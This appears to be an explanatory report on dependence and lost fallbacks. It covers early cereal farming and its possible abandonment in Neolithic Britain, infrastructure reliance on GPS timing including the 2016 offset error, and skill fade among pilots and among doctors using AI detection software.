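Zeder (2017), in *Domestication as a model system for the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, takes a position between the two. She argues that people deliberately altered their surroundings to get more from particular plants and animals, and taught their descendants how to do it. But Jones and colleagues point out that neither she nor Rindos thinks people set out to domesticate plants or invent agriculture, and suggest that unintended selection mattered more at first and deliberate choice more later, once people could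 see the benefits.

A forager who picked half-shattering ears because they were easier to harvest would have made a knowing choice about a crop. To decide to depend on that crop, the forager would have had to consider how later generations would eat if it failed. Evidence that domestication was fast and deliberate would support the view that people made knowing choices about crops, but not necessarily that they decided to depend on them.

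### The population ratchet

Suppose the wild food in a valley can feed 100 people, and cereals raise the limit to 500. The first 100 people to sow barley can stop the next year and lose little. If their numbers then grow by half a per cent a year, the valley reaches 500 people after about 320 years. Its fallback ratio has then dropped from 1 to 0.2, because wild food can feed only one person in five. The population never grows by more than three people in a year, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. Each generation can easily add people, but the larger population can't return to foraging unless most people leave or starve.

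Population rose rapidly when farming reached northwest Europe. In *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis*, Colledge, Conolly and colleagues (2019) date this growth to between about 4000 and 3600 BC and attribute it to the advantages of farming. In *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production*, Bevan, Colledge and colleagues (2017) estimate that the population of Britain and Ireland at first grew by more than 1 per cent a year, which they think must partly reflect farmers arriving from the European mainland.

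Where farming began, people may have taken a long time to become dependent on cereals. Rindos expected people to depend on fewer species as the feedback loop continued. But *Re-analysis of archaeobotanical remains from pre- and early agricultural sites* (Wallace, Jones and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that people in southwest Asia ate a narrower range of wild plants as agriculture began. The first cultivators may have relied on cereals for a long time while keeping an adequate fallback.

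### What farming cost in health and labour

Farming led people to eat more carbohydrate, which Lord and colleagues link to worse teeth and to vitamin and mineral deficiencies. Living with livestock also exposed people to new diseases. Measles most likely came from rinderpest, a cattle virus, and infected nearly every child until vaccines arrived. Crop failures also became more dangerous for people with little else to eat. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes food crises and famine as threats that have become more established since farming began.

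Farming also created new work. Cereals that keep their grain in the ear have to be threshed, and fields have to be cleared, weeded and fertilised. *The Earliest Farming in Britain* (Rowley-Conwy, Gron and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which barley grew on two neighbouring plots for 110 years. The manured plot produced two to four times as much as the other. But figures in a Victorian farming handbook imply that one hectare of cereals needs about as much manure as a cow produces in a year, and farmers have to collect and spread it. Chemical traces in grain from Lismore Fields, one of England's earliest farming sites, suggest that people there were already manuring their crops.

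Some archaeologists call such work a labour trap, because people may have begun farming for the higher yields and discovered the extra work only later. The extra work doesn't establish that farmers were worse off overall. Spengler and colleagues argue that the idea that farming left people worse off comes largely from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who called foragers the original affluent society, and that he exaggerated his data.

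### Did Britain give up cereals?

The archaeobotanists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller proposed in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012) that people in Britain took up cereal farming and later abandoned it, which would mean that the ratchet can turn back. Cereals arrived in about 4000 BC, but between 3300 and 1500 BC most Britons lived mainly by herding, and they built Stonehenge in that period.

Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, base the proposal on more than 700 radiocarbon dates from the remains of crops and wild food plants, using the number of dates from each period as a rough measure of population and diet. Dating the grains themselves matters because later grains can work their way down into older layers, and about 19 per cent of the dated crop remains turned out to be from 500 BC or later. They suggest that by about 2350 BC the population of mainland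 Britain had fallen to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. Dates on wild plants fell to 30 per cent of their earlier number and dates on cereals to about 13 per cent, so wild plants became relatively more important. Stevens and Fuller think a colder, wetter climate had made cereals unreliable.

Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, replied that the importance of cereals probably varied from place to place, and cited Scottish sites where she believed people had continued to grow them. Stevens and Fuller examined 13 of her sites on the Scottish mainland and found that only four clearly had more than ten grains. Three of those dated to between 3400 and 2900 BC, and the fourth was of uncertain date. They accepted that cereals declined more gradually than they had thought, lasting until about 3000 BC, and that a few farms may have continued after that. They had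 already recognised that people on the Scottish islands kept growing cereals until about 2850 BC.

Cereals also leave less evidence than nuts. Rowley-Conwy and colleagues, who include Bishop, explain that people threw hazelnut shells into the fire as waste but tried not to burn grain. Shells also survive burning better. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* found traces of wheat in Scottish pots from about 3600 to 3300 BC, in a region where wheat grains are almost absent. Finding few grains therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people used few cereals. But this bias should affect every period, so it can't easily explain why cereal remains declined and later recovered unless people also changed how they handled food.

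Bevan and colleagues, whose team includes Stevens and Fuller, found a similar pattern in more than 30,000 radiocarbon dates from Britain and Ireland. Hardier barley first replaced wheat, and then hazelnuts and cattle became more important. Colledge and colleagues also link the fall in population across northwest Europe to lower cereal production, as farming shifted to poorer soils. A large decline in British cereals is therefore likely, but its extent is less certain, and a doctoral project at the University of York aims to establish whether it was widespread or local.

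Even if Stevens and Fuller are right, Britons did not simply go back to foraging. They had kept cattle and used their milk since the earliest farming, so they could fall back on food other than grain. Their population still fell to a quarter of its earlier size, as the ratchet would lead us to expect when a crop fails, although bad weather, disease or conflict could also have reduced it. The population of the Scottish islands also appears to have fallen from about 2850 BC, even though people there kept growing cereals.

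Cereals began to return in about 2450 BC, as new people arrived from the European mainland, but became common again only after about 1500 BC. Bevan and colleagues see strong genetic evidence that the newcomers replaced much of the existing population. Many of the people who took up cereals again were therefore probably not descended from those who had given them up.

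## Satellite time in power grids, phone networks and banks

American mobile phone networks came to need satellite time in less than thirty years, whereas people in southwest Asia came to need cereals over many centuries. The time comes from the Global Positioning System (GPS), a fleet of about 30 satellites that the US military operates. Most people know GPS for navigation, but it is also the world's main system for distributing accurate time, according to *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems on the Global Positioning System* (Lombardi, 2021), a study for the US standards institute, NIST.

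### How a GPS receiver works out the time

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which its signal set out. The signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second) and takes at least 65,000 microseconds to reach the ground. A receiver with a perfect clock could multiply each delay by the speed of light to get its distance from each satellite, and three distances would give its position. But an ordinary receiver's clock is wrong by some unknown amount, *b*, which distorts every distance equally:

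measured distance = true distance + *c* × *b*

Here *c* is the speed of light. The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and *b*, so it needs signals from four satellites. It can then use *b* to correct its own clock. Robertson, Fodero and colleagues report that commercial receivers can come within 40 billionths of a second of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's official time.

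Most equipment uses these corrections to steer a local clock. If the satellite signal disappears, the local clock runs uncorrected and drifts, which engineers call holdover. In a test that Lombardi describes, a rubidium atomic clock kept time to within a microsecond for about 73 hours after its antenna was disconnected. A caesium clock stayed within 0.3 microseconds for about eight months, but caesium clocks are too expensive, too large and too hard to maintain for most sites. Holdover is therefore a temporary backup, and how long it lasts depends largely on the quality of the clock.

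### Why the clocks have to agree so closely

Current in the North American power grid alternates 60 times a second. Instruments called phasor measurement units record how far through its cycle the current is at many places at the same instant, and operators compare the readings to judge the state of the grid. One cycle lasts about 16,667 microseconds, so a clock that is wrong by 26.5 microseconds shifts the reading by 26.5/16,667 of a 360-degree cycle, or about 0.57 degrees. That uses up the entire 1 per cent error the industry standard allows. The standard recommends clocks at least ten times more accurate, to within about 2.6 microseconds.

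Power companies also use accurate time to find damage. A fault on a line sends out a pulse at nearly the speed of light, and the company can locate the fault by comparing when the pulse reaches each end of the line. If the towers are 300 metres apart, the clocks at the two ends must agree to within a microsecond to identify the tower nearest the fault.

Mobile base stations hand calls over to one another and often share frequencies, so in many networks they must synchronize their transmissions. The standards Lombardi reviews, which cover several generations of network, require timing accurate to within 1 to 10 microseconds.

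Stock exchanges need accurate clocks to prove which order came first. If an exchange stamps thousands of trades with the same second, no auditor can tell whether it let a large investor jump ahead of a small one. American exchanges had no synchronisation rule until 1998, when regulators required clocks to be accurate to within three seconds. By 2020 the American limit for automated orders was 50,000 microseconds. The European Union has allowed high-frequency traders only 100 microseconds since 2018.

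### A free signal, adopted one clock at a time

Before GPS, the American telephone network took its timing from three caesium clocks underground in Missouri. After the break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1984, seven regional companies each needed a reference clock of similar quality, and GPS later offered a much cheaper one. Once the Air Force declared the system fully operational and available to civilians in 1993, Lombardi writes, accurate timing systems became "almost trivial to build and almost free to use". GPS was a sensible choice for an engineer picking a clock for one base station, who had little reason to ask how many other engineers were choosing it too. Based on the number of cell sites in 2018, Lombardi estimates that American mobile networks had between 350,000 and 1 million GPS clocks.

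Engineers then wrote many industrial specifications around the accuracy that GPS could readily provide, so the equipment depended on GPS from the start. Sensible safety advice also increased the power grid's reliance on this single signal. After a blackout hit eight American states and two Canadian provinces in August 2003, investigators struggled to put thousands of unsynchronised records in order. NERC, the grid's reliability organisation, recommended that all such recorders use GPS time.

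Much of this reliance is hidden inside purchased equipment. A company may buy a time server, which sets the clocks of other computers, without knowing that it contains a GPS receiver. Lombardi describes a building where 10,000 computers rely on one rooftop antenna. The antenna feeds a GPS clock, which sets ten time servers, and each server sets 1,000 computers. Some financial regulators now require a register of suppliers, but it might list the server's manufacturer and still omit the satellite signal.

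Buying a second source of time doesn't necessarily help. Lombardi searched a directory of 191 active public time servers on the internet and found that 185 took their time from GPS. The other six took it from mobile phone signals, which got it from GPS.

### Opening GPS and closing Loran-C

The US government made several deliberate decisions about GPS. It opened the system to civilians, but didn't require anyone to give up another clock. In May 2000 it stopped degrading the civilian signal, which it had done to reserve the best accuracy for the armed forces. This made GPS more attractive, but left phone companies and banks to choose their own fallbacks.

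The US government came closer to deciding to depend on GPS when it closed Loran-C, a radio navigation system that worked independently of the satellites. Loran-C's ground transmitters, some of which radiated as much as a megawatt, were immune to the interference that could drown out the satellites' faint signals. In 1997 engineers began upgrading the system to enhanced Loran, or eLoran, which could also distribute the time. An independent team concluded in 2009 that eLoran was the only system able to back up GPS for all current and potential needs. In 2010 the government switched off every American Loran-C station.

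Although officials had this advice, the reasons Lombardi gives for the closure mostly concern Loran itself. Very few people still used it, industry hadn't committed itself to eLoran, and eLoran would have been less accurate than GPS. A presidential directive of 2004 still required the Department of Transportation to develop and maintain a backup for GPS, so official policy was to have an alternative even as the government shut down the leading candidate. Both points weaken the argument that officials knowingly accepted dependence on GPS. Like the phone companies retiring Britain's copper lines, they were deciding the future of an ageing network, and in doing so they removed a fallback for services that other people ran.

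### How officials discovered the dependence

In 1998 a presidential directive ordered a study of how far American transport relied on GPS. The Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, carried it out. Security concerns helped delay the report until September 2001, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001). The report also found that telecommunications, banking and the internet used GPS clocks, and warned that GPS could not be the only source of precise time for certain critical applications.

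In a wider risk estimate completed in 2011, the Department of Homeland Security called GPS a "largely invisible utility" and concluded that people probably underestimated their dependence significantly and often discovered it only during a disruption. The department marked the document "For Official Use Only". It became public in 2015 through a freedom of information request, according to *US DHS* (2015) by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS.

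In *GPS Disruptions* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the risk estimate incomplete and of limited use for planning. It also found limited progress on the backup ordered in 2004. The two departments responsible had not clearly defined who would do what, or what result would satisfy the directive. Homeland Security had also not measured whether industries' own fallbacks worked. The department rejected the recommendation about its risk estimate, but agreed to plan such measurements and to work more closely with the Department of Transportation.

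Lombardi evaluated each sector separately for NIST. The table combines those findings with the research institute RTI International's 2019 estimates, also made for NIST, of losses from a 30-day outage.

| Sector | Clock accuracy required | Likely result without GPS | Estimated US loss over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone networks | 1 to 10 microseconds | Could not continue operating | $5.5 billion to $14.2 billion (all telecommunications) |
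| Power grid | 2.6 microseconds for phasor measurement units | Would continue, with more labour | $212 million to $338 million |
| Stock exchanges | 100 microseconds (EU, high-frequency trading) to 50,000 (US, automated orders) | Would continue, with less protection against fraud | No substantial loss |

On these findings, phone networks depend on GPS, while the power grid only relies on it. Exchanges are a mixed case because they could still trade without GPS but might be unable to prove the order of trades. They might not notice the problem, since trading would carry on as usual.

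CISA's *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020), from the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, agrees about the grid. It is more optimistic about phone networks in the short term, because operators have good local clocks that can keep systems running for days, weeks or possibly months before service gets much worse. Both assessments could be right, since they concern outages of different lengths. But they rely on specifications, models and expert judgement, and no one had tested them by switching GPS off.

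### The 13-microsecond error of January 2016

An accident in 2016 partly tested this dependence on satellite time. On 25 January the Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite. Ground software calculated a reference date from the oldest satellite on its list. The retired satellite was still on that list, according to *SVN 23* (Curry, 2016). The software fell back on the date GPS time began, in January 1980, and miscalculated a correction that it sent to other satellites.

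Receivers use this correction to convert GPS's internal time to UTC. Leaving aside whole leap seconds, the formula is:

offset = *A*₀ + *A*₁ × (current time − reference time)

*A*₀ is the offset at the reference time and *A*₁ is its rate of change. The total is normally a few billionths of a second. Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues show in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* that the faulty message gave *A*₀ as −13.7 microseconds, with a reference date that receivers would read as May 2014. By the time of the fault, 625 days later, the *A*₁ term came to about +0.7 microseconds. Receivers that applied the whole formula were wrong by 13.0 microseconds, and any that ignored the *A*₁ term were wrong by 13.7.

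Fifteen satellites, half the fleet, broadcast the faulty correction at some point over almost 14 hours. Navigation was unaffected because it uses GPS's internal time, but *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) reports that many thousands of clocks were wrong. *2016 Report on GPS Time Transfer Activities at NIST* (Lombardi, 2016) reports that only about 10 of the about 80 timing receivers whose data NIST could check were unaffected.

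Most of those receivers could have avoided the error. The specification requires a new correction to carry a reference date about 70 hours in the future, and this one's date was almost two years old. Kovach and colleagues calculate that every user on Earth could always receive at least one correct version from another satellite. Some receivers rejected the bad data, but others evidently lacked an adequate check, and few of their buyers would have known to ask about one.

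Curry says the Air Force's system raised no alarm and that operators learned of the problem from users. Chronos, the British timing company where Curry worked, logged its first alert at 00:21 UTC, less than an hour after the first faulty broadcast. The Air Force confirmed the problem at 07:49.

Curry's list of 11 affected customers shows how much their fallbacks differed. A mobile operator with rubidium clocks and backup timing from its network had no trouble, and a private network had a caesium clock as a backup. A transport company's communications network had only GPS clocks, and some of its switches ran without any reference. An international landline company received nearly 2,500 alarms, and about 40 pieces of its equipment went into holdover because they had no backup. Chronos sells timing equipment, so it had a commercial interest in the danger, and its customers weren't a representative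 sample. But other users had problems too. The BBC blamed the satellite fault for interruptions to its digital radio, according to Inside GNSS's *BBC, Chronos Report on Lengthy Disruptions Caused by GPS Timing Problem* (2016), and Dagle (2016) noted trouble with some clocks used in the power industry.

Curry told The Register (2016) that financial companies would not admit to any problems. They may have had few, because an error of 13 microseconds, though several times what most mobile standards allow, is well within even the 100-microsecond limit that Europe later set for high-frequency trading.

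The error was a mild removal test in most respects. It lasted about half a day, and Kovach and colleagues conclude that it did not affect the large majority of GPS users. It is weak evidence of what would happen in a month without GPS. In one respect it was harder than an ordinary outage, because a clock can switch to holdover as soon as it loses its signal but may follow a signal that gives a plausible but wrong time.

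### Why warnings did not produce a fallback

CISA's 2020 report found that alternatives to GPS were already on sale. According to suppliers' figures, which the government had not checked, several could meet every timing requirement of critical infrastructure. But CISA saw no reason to expect wider adoption unless an alternative was free or cheap, or offered users something valuable that GPS did not. Subsidies or regulation could change that. CISA concluded that if systems stopped working without GPS, the cause would be design choices about cost and efficiency, or a lack of information, rather than a lack of options.

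Loran-C's history supports this finding, since few companies used it for timing even while the government was running it. A supplier of backup time has to charge for something that GPS provides for free, and the backup is useful only in the rare event that GPS fails. A phone company that buys the backup pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit in an outage goes to its customers and others who need the network.

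CISA therefore opposed relying on a single government backup, because it would undercut commercial suppliers and might lead phone companies to stop buying the good local clocks that now carry them through outages. The RNT Foundation disagrees, and has urged the government to establish at least one national alternative, as a 2018 law requires. The disagreement is largely about whether users would install the equipment to receive a new signal, without which it couldn't help them in an emergency. To address this, CISA suggested either requiring operators of critical infrastructure to have another time source or building a backup receiver into the same chips as GPS, so that users would hardly notice it.

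### The 2020 order and efforts since

In February 2020 President Trump signed an executive order on the responsible use of positioning, navigation and timing services. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to make available a source of UTC that did not depend on navigation satellites. It also told agencies to identify infrastructure at serious risk and provided for future government contracts to require plans for coping with disruption. A CISA fact sheet illustrates the risk with New York City's $500 million government radio system, which crashed in April 2019 and stayed offline for days because GPS receivers were incorrectly configured.

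The order did more to provide alternatives to GPS than to get companies to use them. NIST had begun sending time over optical fibre in 2019, and *A Resilient Architecture for the Realization and Distribution of Coordinated Universal Time* (Sherman, Arissian and colleagues, 2021) described further methods that NIST had adopted or could adopt. NIST also suggested distributing its time through the Iridium communications satellites and a revived eLoran. The contract requirement would make some suppliers plan for an outage, but CISA's role with private owners was to encourage good practice, and nobody had to decide whether a phone network's dependence on GPS was acceptable.

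Europe has its own navigation satellites, Galileo, and manufacturers increasingly build receivers that use several countries' systems. These receivers protect against a fault in one system, such as the 2016 error or the 11 hours in April 2014 when, Curry notes, every satellite in Russia's system broadcast corrupt data. They offer less protection against jamming or severe space weather, because all the systems use faint signals at similar frequencies. Fibre avoids that weakness, and Britain's National Physical Laboratory already uses it to deliver time to financial markets. The British government said in 2023 that it would develop a proposal for a national eLoran system.

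In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into alternatives to GPS in March 2025. That June, the former national security official Caitlin Durkovich said in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *GNSS* (2025) that users of satellite navigation and timing were still "not all acutely aware" of the risks of depending on it. By May 2026, NIST was asking for comments on new draft guidance about protecting these services, according to the RNT Foundation. Such guidance can make companies aware of the risk but doesn't require them to buy a second clock.

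## Pilots and doctors whose skills fade while the machine does the work

Pilots are expected to take over when an autopilot fails, as doctors are when software that finds growths in the bowel fails. An engineer can look up how long a rubidium clock will keep good time after losing its satellite signal, but there is no data sheet for how well pilots and doctors will perform after years of leaving the work to the machine. They keep their jobs, their licences and their final say over what happens, so a manager looking at the staff list would think they were still a reliable backup, even if they had lost some of the skill they would need.

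### How automation took over routine flying

To fly an airliner on instruments, pilots need hand-eye skills to scan the dials and move the controls, and mental skills to keep track of where the aircraft is, what has to happen next and whether they can trust an instrument. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe how separate systems took over parts of both kinds of work. A flight director works out the control movements, and an autopilot and autothrottle make them. Before departure, pilots type the whole route into a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one waypoint to the next. Another system monitors the aircraft for failures and recommends what to do about many of them.

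Pilots are still supposed to keep track of the flight while the automation is on. For example, the crew should check the computer's calculation of where to begin the descent against a rough one of their own. Many airlines also let pilots switch the automation off occasionally to practise. One stated purpose of automation was to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight, so their skills depend partly on how they use that time.

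In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same would happen to pilots who fly all the time but leave much of the work to automation.

### What 16 airline pilots could still do by hand

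Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer.

The pilots' hand-flying held up well, though only 2 of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. When all 16 flew an arrival that way, they went off course on only 1 of 48 course assignments. They strayed from the assigned altitude 5 times out of 48, compared with once on autopilot, a difference that could have been due to chance. They had more trouble with speed in a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Casner and colleagues call the weaknesses they saw in hand-flying "rustiness".

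The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer. They used radio beacons and charts, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. All but one could tune the equipment to a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made none of the recorded navigation errors. The others generally remembered how to work the equipment, but lost track of where they were or what came next.

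About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the computer and 5 per cent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following along when the computer was navigating and had lost the skill as a result. That is plausible, but people whose minds wander might navigate worse anyway. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they could measure what the pilots couldn't do but not how much skill they had lost.

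### When every airspeed reading is wrong

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults.

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
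| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to stalling |

With the first two faults, another instrument in the cockpit gave the correct reading, but about a third of the pilots didn't visibly check it. All five who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude.

The airspeed fault was harder. An airliner measures its speed from outside air pressure, using small tubes and openings that can become blocked. The simulated blockage made every airspeed display wrong, so comparing them didn't help. A pilot had to notice that the speed made no sense given the engine power and the angle of the nose. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn them that the aircraft was about to stall, or lose much of the lift from its wings. At the first warning, 14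 pilots lowered the nose but only 5 added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the rest had between 4 and 13.

A similar fault led to the crash of Air France flight 447 in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' final report of 2012, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed tubes, the readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

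Investigators of this accident found that the co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. People often cite the accident as proof that automation erodes skill, but the co-pilots may have lacked a skill they had never had the chance to learn. The accident does show that automation can abruptly return control of an aircraft to its crew, and that it may do so in the conditions they have practised least.

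### How aviation regulators responded

Rules already limited how long pilots could go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot could fly in good visibility without passengers after a break of almost two years, but could fly on instruments only if the break was six months or less. These limits make sense for pilots who have stopped flying, but the 16 pilots in the simulator had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and were in no danger of breaching them. Yet none of them still practised navigating by radio beacon alone.

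In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote hand-flying when appropriate. The alert was advisory, and the FAA had little means of telling whether airlines followed it. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. It also lacked an adequate process for assessing their manual flying skills and their ability to monitor automation.

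Airline pilots also have recurrent training and checks. Seven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study said this training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet those seven handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover only a few familiar failures. A pilot who recognises an exercise from the previous year gets little practice at working out what has gone wrong.

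Counting hours of hand-flying could be misleading too. Casner and colleagues think that moving the controls while following the flight director probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. They recommend practicing the mental skills more often, in flight or in training, and suggest that simple computer-based simulators might be good enough. They also suggest that pilots could monitor the automation more actively, but doubt that monitoring can improve much, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that rarely fails.

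### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software can analyse the video as the camera moves and mark possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with such software and 36.7 per cent without it.

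Four Polish clinics introduced this software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The off days let researchers see how doctors performed when the software was briefly taken away. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

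That left 1,443 examinations without AI, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it was probably not due to chance but could have been fairly small. The doctors did not appear to miss more of the most dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

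On days when the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, 2.9 points higher than on days when it was off, so AI seemed to improve detection. But the rate was still 3.1 points lower than in the months before the clinics had AI, although this second difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI, if the doctors in them did worse without it because they had become used to having it.

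Another explanation is that something else lowered detection on both kinds of day. The most obvious candidate is workload. The clinics performed 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

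The patients also changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower detection after AI arrived. Zhou thinks other differences between the two groups probably remained. She also notes that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

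In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but interpreted it as skill reallocation, in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people would need without the tool. They therefore want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to reach definitive conclusions.

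### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

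| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors are a weak test of deskilling because they were still learning. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. AI made no significant difference for the experienced doctors even while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

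Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, think their result may differ from the Polish one because of timing. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any drop in performance may therefore disappear once doctors no longer expect the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI, which also suggests a change of habit. If this explanation is right, a doctor might do worst on the first day without AI and then recover, unlike a clock in holdover, which drifts further the longer its signal is missing. A patient examined on that first day could still be harmed, even if the doctor had only stopped using a skill and not lost it.

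Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years and found that detection without AI held steady, even while doctors were still using it in the other rooms. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, and suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the usual detection rate is a poor measure of what patients would lose without AI.

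The evidence that experienced doctors lose their skill is therefore weak and inconsistent. Hospitals also have good reasons to keep using the software. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the software raised detection among American doctors of every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. A hospital that sees no such benefit can still easily stop using the software if it acts early. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried it for three months, found no significant improvement and did not continue.

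### More cancers found with less reading

The benefits of AI in breast screening are better established. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

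Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, but this difference could have been due to chance.

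This trial provides much stronger evidence than the Polish study because it assigned women at random and included more than 70 times as many people. But it compared screening with and without AI, and was not designed to find out how well radiologists would read unaided after years of using AI. Its radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The results therefore come from people who already knew how to read mammograms, and a screening programme would need a continuing supply of them. Gommers told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

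### If hospitals plan their staffing around the saving

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and has 40 readers. Each mammogram needs two readings, so each reader does 5,000 a year. If AI cuts the total from 200,000 readings to 112,000, the programme could keep all 40 readers, each doing 2,800. It would still have enough people to do the work without AI, but each would get 44 per cent less practice. Or it could keep only 22 readers, each doing about as many readings as before. Their skills might stay sharp, but without AI they could do only about 110,000 of the 200,000 readings, a fallback ratio of 0.55. They could read every mammogram once but not twice, so the programme would have to accept a lower standard or screen fewer women.

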